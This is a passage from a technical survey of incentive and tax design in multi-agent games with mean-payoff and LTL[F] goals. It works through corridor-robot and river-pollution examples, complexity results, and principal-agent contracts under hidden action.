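If both conditions hold, the agents can sustain ρ with the same kind of permanent punishment that agents with LTL goals use, because agent i gets at most zᵢ if it deviates, which is no more than its payoff on ρ. Conversely, suppose ρ is an equilibrium run, and let zᵢ be the highest punishment value that agent i could reach with a single deviation from ρ. All the moves on ρ are then zᵢ-secure by definition. If payᵢ(ρ) were below zᵢ, agent i could make that deviation and secure zᵢ, so ρ would not be an equilibrium run.

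### The corridor with payoffs

Suppose each robot receives 1 for each of its own deliveries and 0 otherwise, so w₁(D₁) = w₂(D₂) = 1 and the other six numbers are 0. Either robot can still block the other by going in every round, so all punishment values are 0. Every move is 0-secure and no payoff is below 0, so every looping run is an equilibrium run, as with LTL goals.

Now the owner pays robot 1 a reward of 1 whenever robot 2 delivers, at a cost of 1. Robot 1 then receives 1 in both D₁ and D₂, and nothing in jams or idle rounds. Because robot 1 knows robot 2's deterministic strategy, it can always choose the opposite action, waiting when robot 2 goes and going when robot 2 waits. Its punishment value therefore rises from 0 to 1, while robot 2's stays at 0.

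By the theorem, robot 1 must now average at least 1 on every equilibrium run. It never receives more than 1 in a round, so the loop at the end of the run must consist entirely of deliveries.

| Run | Payoffs without rewards | Equilibrium run? | Payoffs with the reward | Equilibrium run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | 1/2 and 1/2 | yes | 1 and 1/2 | yes |
| One jam, then turn-taking | 1/2 and 1/2 | yes | 1 and 1/2 | yes |
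| Jam, d₁, d₂, repeated | 1/3 and 1/3 | yes | 2/3 and 1/3 | no |
| Endless jam | 0 and 0 | yes | 0 and 0 | no |
| Both wait for ever | 0 and 0 | yes | 0 and 0 | no |
| Only robot 1 delivers | 1 and 0 | yes | 1 and 0 | yes |

Equilibria still exist, including turn-taking, so the scheme implements F G ¬c in every equilibrium. Before the reward, robot 2 could make robot 1 accept jams by threatening to go in every round. That threat no longer works, because carrying it out would now give robot 1 a steady reward.

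A budget of 1 allows nine reward schemes, one for each of the eight combinations of robot and state and one that gives no reward. Only two of them implement F G ¬c in every equilibrium: rewarding robot 1 when robot 2 delivers, and rewarding robot 2 when robot 1 delivers. Giving robot 1 an extra reward for its own deliveries does not help, because robot 2 can still hold robot 1's average payoff to 0. Rewarding robot 1 for jams makes endless jamming attractive.

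### What the reward cannot do

No reward scheme of this kind makes every equilibrium satisfy G ¬c, whatever the budget. Given any scheme and any equilibrium run under it, inserting one jam at the start changes neither robot's average payoff. In the corridor the next state depends only on the latest choices, so a robot's punishment value is the same in every state, and the added move is as secure as the others. The new run is therefore also an equilibrium run, and it violates G ¬c.

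Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes cannot always secure safety goals, and suggest letting rewards depend on history. Such rewards are enough in the corridor. Suppose the owner pays robot 1 an extra 1 in D₁ and an extra 2 in D₂ until the first jam, and nothing afterwards. Robot 1 can then receive 2 in every round by always choosing the opposite of robot 2's action, but can never average more than 1 after a jam. So robot 1 has a profitable deviation from any run that contains a jam, while turn-taking remains an equilibrium. A machine with two internal states can run this scheme, and every equilibrium under it satisfies G ¬c. In general, though, there are infinitely many possible machines, so the search described below does not work for history-dependent rewards.

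The static result also depends on the robots not randomising. If robot 2 could toss a coin in every round, robot 1 could choose the opposite action only half the time. Robot 1's punishment value would then fall to 1/2, and the robots could again jam in every second round in equilibrium, with robot 1 delivering in between. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that when strategies may be randomised, no algorithm can decide for every game with average payoffs whether an equilibrium exists.

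Unlimited memory causes a different difficulty. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives an example with one agent and two states, worth 0 and 1. The agent must visit the state worth 0 infinitely often. With finite memory its average stays below 1, because that state takes up a fixed share of the loop. With unlimited memory it can stay in the state worth 1 for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on between visits, and its average is exactly 1. Robots with unlimited memory could space out their jams in the same way. Robot 1 would still average 1, so this would be an equilibrium run, but F G ¬c would fail because the jams would never stop, although they would become arbitrarily rare.

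### The algorithm, line by line

The theorem reduces finding an equilibrium to finding a path. Given a game, a formula φ and a budget β, the algorithm for implementation in some equilibrium has five steps. "Guess" has its usual meaning in complexity theory, so an actual program would have to try the possibilities.

1. **Guess a solution.** The algorithm guesses a reward scheme κ with a cost of at most β. For each agent i it also guesses a state sᵢ and a punishment rule, which tells the other agents what to do in each state to hold agent i down.
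2. **Add the rewards.** It replaces each wᵢ(s) by wᵢ(s) + κᵢ(s).
3. **Compute the thresholds.** It sets zᵢ to the best average that agent i can achieve from sᵢ against the guessed rule. Since the rule fixes what everyone else does, agent i is alone in a finite graph and only needs to reach the loop with the highest average. A standard algorithm finds that loop in polynomial time.
4. **Delete insecure moves.** It removes every move that is not zᵢ-secure for some agent i.
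5. **Search for a run.** If what remains contains a run that satisfies φ and gives each agent at least zᵢ, the answer is yes.

A bad guess in the first step never makes the algorithm accept a run that isn't an equilibrium. With a weak punishment rule, the algorithm overestimates what an agent can secure, so it may overlook an equilibrium. Some other guess contains the best rules, and with those the algorithm finds any equilibrium it overlooked.

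The paper's fourth step also deletes every state where punᵢ(s) ≤ zᵢ for some agent. The inequality seems to be reversed, because these are the states where punishment works. As written, the step would delete all four states in the corridor without rewards and leave no equilibria. The same line appears in the 2022 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues on rational verification. Ummels and Wojtczak delete only moves, which is enough because a secure move never leads to a state with a punishment value above the threshold.

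For implementation in every equilibrium, the first four steps stay the same, but the fifth has two checks. Some run must give each agent at least zᵢ, so that an equilibrium exists, and no such run may violate φ. The printed algorithm makes the second check only for the thresholds it has guessed. This is not enough in general, because a run that violates φ may be an equilibrium run under different thresholds, so the check has to cover every combination of the agents' punishment values. Gutierrez and colleagues do cover all of them in their complexity proof for GR(1) goals, so the error in the pseudocode does not affect the result. In the corridor, the two versions agree because each robot has only one punishment value.

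### A linear program for goals about what recurs

The difficulty of the last step depends on the language in which the goal is written. For a general LTL formula, the algorithm checks φ together with the conditions payᵢ ≥ zᵢ in an extension of LTL that can state bounds on averages. For a GR(1) goal, which says that if certain conditions ψ₁, …, ψₘ all recur then so do θ₁, …, θₙ, linear programming can replace this check. Linear programming determines, in polynomial time, whether any numbers satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

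Only the loop at the end of a run matters for a GR(1) goal and for the averages. The program therefore describes a loop by counting how often it uses each transition. Let xₑ be the number of times the loop uses transition e. The constraints are:

- xₑ ≥ 0 for every transition, and the sum of all xₑ is at least 1, so the loop is not empty;
- for every state, the loop enters it as often as it leaves it;
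- for every agent i, the sum of (wᵢ(target of e) − zᵢ)·xₑ is at least 0, where wᵢ includes the rewards.

The last constraint subtracts the threshold from every payoff, so that a non-negative total means an average of at least zᵢ. A further constraint expresses the GR(1) goal, which holds if some ψ stops recurring or if all the θs recur. The algorithm therefore solves one program for each ψ, in which the loop must never enter a state where that ψ is true. It solves one more program in which, for every θ, the loop must enter a state where that θ is true. The goal is achievable if any of these programs has a solution.

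The corridor with the reward gives a small example. The thresholds are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. After subtraction, robot 1 receives 0 for each delivery by either robot and −1 for each jam or idle round. Its constraint becomes

−(number of jams) − (number of idle rounds) ≥ 0,

so both numbers must be 0. To look for a bad equilibrium the owner adds the requirement that the loop contain at least one jam. The program then has no solution, which proves that F G ¬c holds on every equilibrium run.

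Two details of the published program need repair. First, its constraints allow a "loop" made of separate pieces, such as one cycle in each of two parts of the game that no path connects. The algorithm can avoid this by also guessing which transitions the loop uses and checking that they are connected and that the game can reach them. Second, on a run that violates a GR(1) goal, every ψ recurs and some θ does not. The paper searches for such runs by testing these two conditions with separate linear programs. Two different loops could then each pass one test, so a single program has to require both conditions.

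### How hard the problem is

| Question | LTL goal | GR(1) goal |
|---|---|---|
| Can the budget implement the goal in some equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Can the budget implement the goal in every equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The one-round tax problem is also in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. All these classes are believed to be far below 2EXPTIME, where the problems with LTL goals for the agents lie. The difference comes from the agents' preferences, because describing the preference of an agent that maximises an average requires no automaton, and punishing that agent requires no memory.

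Designing rewards for some equilibrium is also no harder, at this level of detail, than checking a game whose payoffs are fixed, because the check already involves guessing punishment rules and the reward scheme can be guessed along with them. The extra guess does make the search larger in practice. In the corridor, a budget of 1 allows 9 schemes and a budget of 10 allows 43,758.

For GR(1) goals, requiring success in every equilibrium adds a second layer of difficulty, because the principal must find a scheme under which all the equilibria are good. Gutierrez and colleagues prove this by encoding a problem about a logical formula with two groups of variables. The principal's rewards set the first group, and one agent then sets the second group to try to make the formula false. The other agent receives an average payoff of 1 if the formula is true, and otherwise can get 2/3 in a dead end.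 The principal wants to keep the game out of the dead end, and succeeds exactly when its choice makes the formula true however the opposing agent sets the second group.

A principal may also want the least budget that works, which is 1 for F G ¬c in every equilibrium of the corridor. In general, binary search finds the least budget, and with GR(1) goals it takes polynomially many calls to a solver that decides whether a given budget is enough. The hardness proof for implementation in some equilibrium uses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. A single agent can tour the cities or retire to a state with a payoff of M per round, where M is the length of the longest road. Each leg of a tour gives a payoff of M minus its length. The principal has to make up for the length of every leg to make touring as attractive as retiring, so the least budget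 equals the length of the shortest tour.

Gutierrez and colleagues report no implementation or experiments. They suggest extending EVE, the group's tool for checking equilibria, and expect the lower complexity to make this practical.

### Welfare

A scheme can satisfy the principal's formula and still leave some agents badly off. Gutierrez and colleagues measure welfare in two ways. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, and egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent. The principal can require either one to reach a threshold t.

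One example changes the grid so that one robot spends 2 units of energy per move instead of 1. Without rewards, its average in equilibrium drops to −1/2, while the other robot's remains 1/2. One robot is therefore running out of energy, even though the sum of 0 looks sustainable. An egalitarian threshold of 0 detects the problem. Even with this threshold, a robot's balance may be negative for a while, since the average does not limit losses over any finite stretch.

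In the corridor, the owner's reward of 1 may leave robot 2 with an average payoff of 0, because robot 1 may make every delivery. Suppose the owner also pays robot 2 a reward of 1 whenever robot 1 delivers, for a total cost of 2. Both punishment values are then 1, and each robot averages 1 on every equilibrium run. This raises egalitarian welfare in the worst equilibrium from 0 to 1. The deliveries may still be no better shared, because robot 2 can collect compensation without ever delivering. An owner who wants G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ has to include it in the goal formula.

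According to the paper, welfare thresholds leave all four complexity results unchanged, but the argument has a gap. The definition applies the threshold to the worst equilibrium under the scheme, while the procedure for implementation in some equilibrium only looks for one equilibrium that satisfies the goal and reaches the threshold. In the corridor without rewards, with the goal F G ¬c and an egalitarian threshold of 1/2, the procedure accepts because turn-taking gives both robots 1/2. It should reject under the definition, since endless jamming is also an equilibrium and gives both robots 0. The stated results therefore fit a principal who can recommend an equilibrium and only needs that one to be fair.

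### Comparison with agents whose goals come first

When the robots have the preferences that Hyland and colleagues assume, no tax implements F G ¬c in every equilibrium, but when they maximise an average payoff, a reward of 1 is enough. A tax would also work in the average-payoff case. The owner could tax robot 1 by 1 for each of its own deliveries and by any positive amount for each jam. Robot 1 would then receive 0 whenever there is no jam, whoever delivers, and would refuse to keep jamming. The results differ because money can make up for a lost delivery when robots maximise an average payoff, so the other robot's threat to block the corridor is no longer effective.

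The obvious tax, a charge of t on each robot for every jam, is still a poor choice, because raising it makes jams rarer but never rules them out. Each robot can avoid the charge by waiting, so its average payoff in equilibrium must be at least 0, and its deliveries must offset the charges. If jams take up a share x of all rounds, each robot needs to deliver in at least a share t·x. Jams and deliveries together can't exceed all rounds, so x + 2t·x ≤ 1, which gives x ≤ 1/(2t + 1). With t = 3, the robots can still jam in one round out of seven and make three deliveries each in the other six.

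The two kinds of agent also differ in what the principal can achieve in some equilibrium. A large enough budget can implement any formula that some run of the game satisfies if agents maximise an average, whereas if agents put their goals first, taxes can only implement a formula that already holds on an equilibrium run of the game without costs. A principal who mistakes one kind of agent for the other could therefore offer a reward that is guaranteed to work for the assumed kind but doesn't stop the robots from jamming.

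## What changes when goals are satisfied by degrees?

Robots that put their goals first would not give up a delivery for any amount of money, while those that maximise an average payoff care only about the money. Many agents are less extreme. A courier firm may want both regular deliveries and low taxes, and may accept less of one for enough of the other. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced LTL[F], a logic that can describe such preferences, in *Formally Reasoning about Quality* (2016). Its formulas take numbers as values instead of being just true or false. *Incentive Design for Rational Agents*, by Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues (2024), uses LTL[F] for the goals of both the agents and the principal.

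### Formulas with values

In their version, each label has a value between −1 and 1 in each state, and each formula has a value in the same range on each run. The grammar keeps "next" and "until" but replaces "not" and "or" with any set F of functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. "Not" becomes −x, "or" becomes the maximum and "and" becomes the minimum. The value of X φ is the value of φ one round later. The value of φ U ψ at time t is

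sup over t′ ≥ t of min(ψ at t′, the smallest value of φ from t to t′ − 1).

The value of F φ is therefore the highest value φ takes in any round, and the value of G φ is the lowest. If every label is −1 or 1 and the only functions are "not", "or" and "and", the result is ordinary LTL.

Suppose the owner of the corridor gives each state a value m for movement: 1 for a delivery, 0 when nothing moves and −1 for a jam. The formula X G m skips the starting state because nothing has moved yet.

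| Run | X G m | F G m | G F m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both wait for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One jam, then turn-taking | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jam, d₁, d₂, repeated | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Endless jam | −1 | −1 | −1 |

X G m gives one jam the same value as endless jamming because it measures only how bad the worst round is. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) includes a goal that behaves the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, a delivery vehicle that meets its other requirements scores 1 if it never travels in bad weather and ½ if it ever does.

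Other functions in F can combine several wishes. *Synthesis of Controllable Nash Equilibria in Quantitative Objective Games* (Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli, 2018) uses a weighted average to grade the response to a request, again from 0 to 1. A grant that comes at once and lasts two rounds scores 1. One that comes at once but lasts only one round scores 2/3, and one that comes a round late scores 1/3.

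A formula can take only finitely many values (at most 2 to the power of its length when the labels are simply true or false), so no formula can express a long-run average, which can take infinitely many. For example, a robot that delivers in one round out of every n has an average of 1/n. LTL[F] also has no built-in way to give early events more weight than late ones, since the operator F ("eventually") gives a good round full value even if it is a million rounds away. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) addresses this with formulas in which an event counts less the later it occurs.

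### Incentives that reset variables

The principal in this model may reset a chosen set U of variables, such as the tax that each agent pays. An incentive scheme gives each variable in U a new value between −1 and 1, which must differ from the old value by a multiple of a fixed step size g. Schemes can again be static or dynamic, but they depend only on states, not on actions. To tax an action, the principal therefore needs a game whose states record what the agents just did, as the states of the corridor do. The set U should also leave out whatever the principal cares about, because otherwise a regulator, for example, could raise the variable for water quality without making the water any cleaner.

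In the corridor, we can now give each robot a goal that weighs deliveries against taxes:

γᵢ = λ·G F dᵢ + (1 − λ)·G(−tᵢ).

Here dᵢ is 1 in the state where robot i delivers and −1 elsewhere, tᵢ is its tax, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the owner sets both taxes to 1 in the jam state and 0 elsewhere. On any run with a jam, the second term contributes −(1 − λ), so robot i gets at most 2λ − 1. By waiting in every round, it would avoid all jams and get at least −λ. If λ is below 1/3, waiting is better than any run with a jam, so no equilibrium run contains one. Turn-taking is still an equilibrium because it gives each robot the most it can get. The tax therefore implements G ¬c in every equilibrium.

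If the owner also pays a subsidy of 1 in every state without a jam, the same argument works for every λ below ½. When λ is ½ or more, no static or dynamic scheme works. A robot that keeps delivering gets at least 2λ − 1 however large its tax, and a robot that the other has shut out gets at most 1 − 2λ however large its subsidy. The threat to block the corridor therefore sustains recurring jams, as it does among robots that put their goals first.

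The static tax secures a safety goal here, which no static scheme could do in the corridor when robots cared about long-run averages. A single jam doesn't change a long-run average, but it permanently lowers the value of G(−tᵢ), which depends only on the worst round. This also makes the tax fragile. After one accidental jam has lowered that value, further jams don't reduce it further, so endless jamming is again an equilibrium of the remaining game.

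### The river

Hyland and colleagues illustrate their model with two firms that share a river and a village downstream. In each round, each firm either cleans its waste water, which leaves it with a utility of 0.2, or discharges it untreated, which leaves it with 0.4. Pollution starts at level 0. It rises by one level if both firms discharge, stays the same if only one does, and falls by one, if it can, when both clean. At level k the river is ruined for good. Water quality q is 1 − 2i/k at level i, so it runs from 1 down to −1. The village gets a utility of q if it uses the river and 0 if it uses another source. Firm a's goal is G(uₐ − tₐ), where uₐ is its utility and tₐ its tax, and the village's goal is G u₃. The regulator can reset the two taxes in steps of 0.2, and its objective is

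G(q = 1 ∧ t₁ ≥ 0 ∧ t₂ ≥ 0).

As printed, the firms' goals give them no reason to prefer discharging when there are no taxes. The starting state gives everyone a utility of 0, so an "always" goal can never be worth more than 0, and without taxes it is worth exactly 0 whatever the firm does. Putting "next" in front of each agent's goal fixes this by starting the evaluation one state later.

With that change, an untaxed firm gets 0.4 if it discharges in every round and 0.2 if it ever cleans. So in every equilibrium both firms always discharge, the river is dead after k rounds, and the village gets at most 0.

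The regulator's objective holds if at least one firm cleans in each round and no tax is negative. A tax of 0.2 on discharging leaves a firm indifferent, so the smallest tax that reliably works is 0.4. Hyland and colleagues argue that a static tax on one firm is unfair and a static tax on both wastes profits. They recommend a dynamic scheme that taxes the firms in alternate rounds, and call it fair and efficient. The table tests this claim, and its last column gives the firms' average profits per round, which their goals do not measure.

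| Tax of 0.4 on discharging | Firm 1's goal | Firm 2's goal | Village's goal | Average profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Firm 1 only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Both firms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | at most 0.3 and 0.3 |

By the firms' own goals, alternating is no better than taxing both. Each firm has to clean in every second round, and its goal counts only the worst round. It does not even have a reason to discharge in its untaxed rounds, so the higher profits may never appear. The gain becomes visible if we change each firm's goal to the worst average over two successive rounds:

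X G(½(uₐ − tₐ) + ½ X(uₐ − tₐ)).

Under the alternating tax, each firm now does best by cleaning in taxed rounds and discharging in the others, which gives it 0.3. Taxing both firms in every round still gives each 0.2.

The dilemma for static taxes is also weaker than the example suggests. Since the states record the last joint action, the regulator can tax both firms 0.4 when both have just discharged and not tax them otherwise. With the worst-round goals, a firm gets at most 0 on any run where this tax is charged, but it could get 0.2 by always cleaning, so the river stays clean in every equilibrium. The rule treats the firms alike, neither firm pays tax in equilibrium, and they can take turns cleaning. However, the rule also allows an equilibrium in which firm 2 does all the cleaning, whereas the alternating tax determines whose turn it is to clean.

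In his thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Hyland defines a static scheme more narrowly, as a single assignment of values that holds throughout the game. Under this definition, a firm pays the same tax whether it cleans or discharges, so discharging always earns it 0.2 more and no static scheme can save the river. The thesis nevertheless repeats the example in which static taxes work.

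The definition also determines how many schemes there are. Each tax can take 11 values between −1 and 1, so there are 121 assignments for the two taxes, or 36 without subsidies. The thesis's definition allows only these 121 static schemes. The 2024 definition lets each state have its own assignment. With k = 5, the game has 49 states (the starting state, plus six pollution levels times eight joint actions), so there are 121⁴⁹ schemes, or about 10¹⁰². The 2024 paper gives a formula that yields 6⁵ = 7,776, which matches neither definition, and the thesis omits it. The complexity results still hold, because even under the wider 2024 definition a scheme is a table with one row per state.

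A regulator could also make welfare the objective. Almagor and colleagues show that LTL[F] can express both utilitarian welfare, scaled to an average, and egalitarian welfare. They also use the price of anarchy, the ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In the river, the three values add up to at most 1.6, but to only 0.8 in every untaxed equilibrium, so the ratio is 2. Taxing firm 1 alone reduces it to 1. In general the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose agent 1 controls x and wants x to be true and y false, while agent 2 controls y and wants at least one of them to be true. Both succeed if only x is true, but agent 1 fails in another equilibrium, where only y is true. If welfare gives agent 2's success a weight of 1/100 and agent 1's the rest, the ratio is 100.

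### Writing "this is an equilibrium" as a formula

To search for schemes automatically, Hyland and colleagues need to state in logic that a choice of strategies is an equilibrium. They can do this in Strategy Logic, which extends temporal logic with formulas that refer to strategies. In these formulas, ∃x means "for some strategy x", ∀x means "for every strategy x", and (i, x) means that agent i uses x.

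The order of the quantifiers matters. In the corridor, compare

∀y ∃x (1, x)(2, y) X G(d₁ ∨ d₂) and ∃x ∀y (1, x)(2, y) X G(d₁ ∨ d₂).

The first formula is true, because robot 1 can pick its strategy knowing robot 2's and always choose the opposite action. The second is false, because whatever strategy robot 1 commits to, robot 2 has one that makes the same choices, and then no robot delivers.

Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours*, combine Strategy Logic with LTL[F] in a logic called SL[F]. The value of ∃x φ is the highest that any strategy x can give φ, and the value of ∀x φ is the lowest. If x₁, …, xₙ are the agents' strategies, the formula for a Nash equilibrium is

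NE(x₁, …, xₙ) = ⋀ᵢ ∀y [γᵢ when agent i switches to y ≤ γᵢ when nobody switches].

The comparison ≤ is a function in F that returns 1 if it holds and −1 if it fails, so the formula has value 1 exactly when no agent can gain by switching strategies. Bouyer and colleagues can also measure how far strategies are from equilibrium by replacing the comparison with the largest gain any agent could make. In the untaxed river example, if both firms clean in every round whatever the other does, their strategies are 0.2 from equilibrium.

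For an objective φ, the two questions about equilibria then become

- "some": ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [NE ∧ φ], whose value is the best that φ reaches in an equilibrium, or −1 if there is none;
- "every": ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ [NE → φ], whose value is the worst that φ reaches in an equilibrium, or 1 if there is none.

Implementation in every equilibrium also needs the condition ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ NE, since an equilibrium has to exist.

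### The principal as an extra player

A static scheme changes the values in the game once and for all, so an algorithm can check the formulas directly on the changed game. For dynamic schemes, Hyland and colleagues turn the principal into player n + 1 and split each round in two:

1. In state v, only the principal's action counts. It picks an assignment θ of values to the variables in U, and the game moves to a copy of v in which those values apply.
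2. In that copy, only the agents' actions count, and the game moves on to the next ordinary state.

The principal thus sees the whole history before it sets the incentives, and the agents respond to incentives already in force. A dynamic scheme is a strategy for the new player. In the river example with k = 5, the number of states grows from 49 to 49 + 49 × 121 = 5,978.

Each goal must be adapted to the longer rounds, so "next" becomes "next but one". The printed translation of "until" contains a mistake. To ignore half of the positions, it gives both sides of the "until" the value 1 there. A value of 1 on the right-hand side satisfies the "until" at once, so every "eventually" would be worth 1 and every "always" −1. To fix the translation without changing the idea, the right-hand side should have the value −1 at the ignored positions, which should be the agents' positions and not the principal's.

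### What each alternation costs

A strategy assigns an action to every history, so it labels the tree of all histories. To check the quantifier "for some strategy", the algorithm builds an automaton that reads such trees and guesses the labels. This works for a nondeterministic automaton because it is in only one state at each node of the tree, so it makes only one guess there.

"For every strategy" means that no strategy fails, so the algorithm has to negate the automaton. Negation is easy for an alternating automaton, which can send several copies of itself down one branch and require all of them to accept. But those copies might guess different labels for the same history, so the algorithm must convert the automaton back into a nondeterministic one before the next guess. The conversion can make the automaton exponentially larger, because each new state has to keep track of many old ones.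 Several quantifiers of the same kind in a row need only one conversion, so the running time depends on how often the formula alternates between "some" and "every". With k alternations, the check takes (k + 1)-fold exponential time.

The NE formula begins with "for every deviation y", which gives the following results.

| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given scheme work in some equilibrium? | ∃ strategies, ∀ deviations | 2EXPTIME-complete |
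| Does a given scheme work in every equilibrium? | ∀ strategies, ∃ deviation | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is there a static scheme that works in some, or in every, equilibrium? | guess a scheme, then check it | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is there a dynamic scheme that works in some equilibrium? | ∃ scheme, ∃ strategies, ∀ deviations | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is there a dynamic scheme that works in every equilibrium? | ∃ scheme, ∀ strategies, ∃ deviation | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 3EXPTIME |

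"Works" means that the objective reaches a given threshold. "Every deviation" becomes "some deviation" in the second and last rows because NE is on the left of an implication, which negates it. The results also hold for two stricter kinds of equilibrium, one of which covers deviations by groups of agents.

Graded goals are thus no harder to verify than goals that are either true or false. They also make the last question decidable, whereas no upper bound was known for the corresponding question in the tax model with goals first. That model uses long-run averages, which can take infinitely many values, while a formula of LTL[F] can take only finitely many. The running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals, which are usually short. It also grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write the step size g, so a principal can save time by choosing coarse steps.

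The gap in the last row was still open in April 2026, when Hyland conjectured in his thesis that the 3EXPTIME upper bound is tight. A closely related result gives some reason to doubt this conjecture. Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (2022), study a designer who controls one player and wants that player's LTL goal to hold in every equilibrium among the others. A 2016 paper had put this problem in 2EXPTIME, but Almagor and colleagues pointed out that its analysis had missed an alternation, which raised the bound to 3EXPTIME. Kupferman and Shenwald restored the 2EXPTIME bound with a different algorithm.

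They label the designer's strategy tree with a certificate instead of translating the problem into Strategy Logic. For every run on which the designer's goal fails, the certificate lists agents who also miss their own goals, along with deviations that would achieve those agents' goals. An automaton can check the strategy and the certificate together, which avoids the third exponential.

The principal in the enlarged game is such a designer. If all goals are ordinary LTL formulas and the principal only switches variables between true and false, Kupferman and Shenwald's bound should apply here and close the gap. For graded goals, a certificate would have to record each agent's value instead of whether it wins or loses. That looks feasible with finitely many values, but nobody seems to have published a proof.

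### Auctions and other mechanisms

The same logic can describe the rules of an auction. Suppose the owner sells the next passage through the corridor. The passage is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to each robot, in steps of 0.2, and both robots submit sealed bids in the same steps. The higher bid wins, and ties go to robot 1. The winner's utility is the worth of the passage minus the price, and the loser's is 0. The owner wants honest bidding to be each robot's best policy whatever the other does. If hᵢ is the strategy of bidding the true worth, the formula is

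⋀ᵢ ∀y₁ ∀y₂ [γᵢ when both robots follow y₁ and y₂ ≤ γᵢ when robot i switches to hᵢ].

If the winner pays its own bid, the formula has value −1. For example, suppose the passage is worth 0.8 to robot 1 and robot 2 bids 0.4. Robot 1 gains nothing by bidding 0.8, but gains 0.2 by bidding 0.6. If the winner instead pays the loser's bid, the formula has value 1. A robot's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A robot that bids honestly never pays more than the passage is worth to it, and never loses when winning would have brought it a gain.

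To synthesise an auction, the owner would leave the payments unspecified and search for a payment rule that gives the formula the value 1. With six possible bids per robot, there are 36 pairs of bids. If each robot's payment can take six values, there are 36³⁶ possible rules, or about 10⁵⁶. The rule may depend on the bids but not on what the passage is truly worth to each robot, since the owner doesn't know this. A logic for auctions therefore has to represent what each party knows. In *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (2021), Maubert and colleagues extend SL[F] with imperfect information and operators for knowledge. Mittelmann and colleagues study synthesis in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms* (2022), and Belardinelli and colleagues (2022) apply strategic reasoning to repeated auctions for advertising keywords.

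## What if the principal sees only part of what happens, or the world is random?

Most of the schemes so far need a principal who sees every state or action, and a game in which the same choices always lead to the same next state. In practice, often neither condition holds. A manager who hires a cleaner may inspect the building only now and then, and a robot that should be waiting may roll forward by mistake.

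### Contracts that pay for what the principal sees

Economists call the cleaner's case moral hazard, because the agent acts after agreeing to a contract and the principal can't see what it does. Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*, model this with games in which each agent sets its true-or-false variables once. As in their work on taxes, agents put their goals first and then try to keep costs low, but the principal now sees only a set O of the variables. A contract offers agent i a payment κᵢ(o) ≥ 0 that depends only on o, the observed values of the variables in O.

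Let cᵢ(v) be agent i's cost in outcome v, cᵢ* its largest possible cost and κᵢ* the largest payment that the contract offers it. Its utility is

1 + cᵢ* + κᵢ(o) − cᵢ(v) if v achieves its goal, and −κᵢ* + κᵢ(o) − cᵢ(v) otherwise.

Subtracting κᵢ* ensures that no payment can persuade an agent to give up its goal.

The principal wants its formula φ to hold, and it also wants to know that φ holds. After seeing o, it can ask two questions:

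- E-Nash verifiability: does φ hold in some equilibrium that is consistent with o?
- A-Nash verifiability: does φ hold in every equilibrium that is consistent with o?

The principal can conclude that it got what it wanted only if the answer to the A-Nash question is "yes". But the answer is also vacuously "yes" if no equilibrium is consistent with o. The E-Nash problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the A-Nash problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂ᵖ.

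A principal can achieve its goal without knowing it, as a single round in the corridor shows. Suppose the owner's camera covers only robot 1. Waiting costs robot 1 one unit and going costs it nothing, robot 2 has no costs, and neither robot has a goal of its own. Robot 1 goes in every equilibrium, while robot 2 may do either. If robot 2 waits, there is no jam and the owner's goal is achieved. But the owner sees only that robot 1 went, and so can't rule out a jam. If the owner pays robot 1 two units for waiting, robot 1 waits in every equilibrium, and the owner can see that it waited and knows there was no jam.

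Payments to a visible agent can also change what a hidden one does. In an example from the paper, agent 1 controls p₁, agent 2 controls p₂, and the principal wants p₂ to be true but sees only p₁. The table gives the costs to agents 1 and 2.

| | p₂ true | p₂ false |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ true | 10 and 1 | 10 and 2 |
| p₁ false | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Without a contract, both agents choose false. If the principal pays agent 1 slightly more than 9 for making p₁ true, agent 2 then saves money by making p₂ true. A principal who could see p₂ would only have to pay agent 2 slightly more than 1. Because agent 2's action is hidden, the principal pays about nine times as much, and the money goes to agent 1, whose choice the principal doesn't care about. Hyland and colleagues remark that controlling what an employer can observe is lucrative for an employee.

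### What hidden action puts out of reach

The levelling tax no longer always works, because the principal can't level the costs of choices it can't tell apart. A contract can make an outcome an equilibrium if and only if the outcome is an equilibrium of the game without costs and no agent can cut its costs by switching to a choice that changes neither what the principal observes nor whether the agent achieves its goal.

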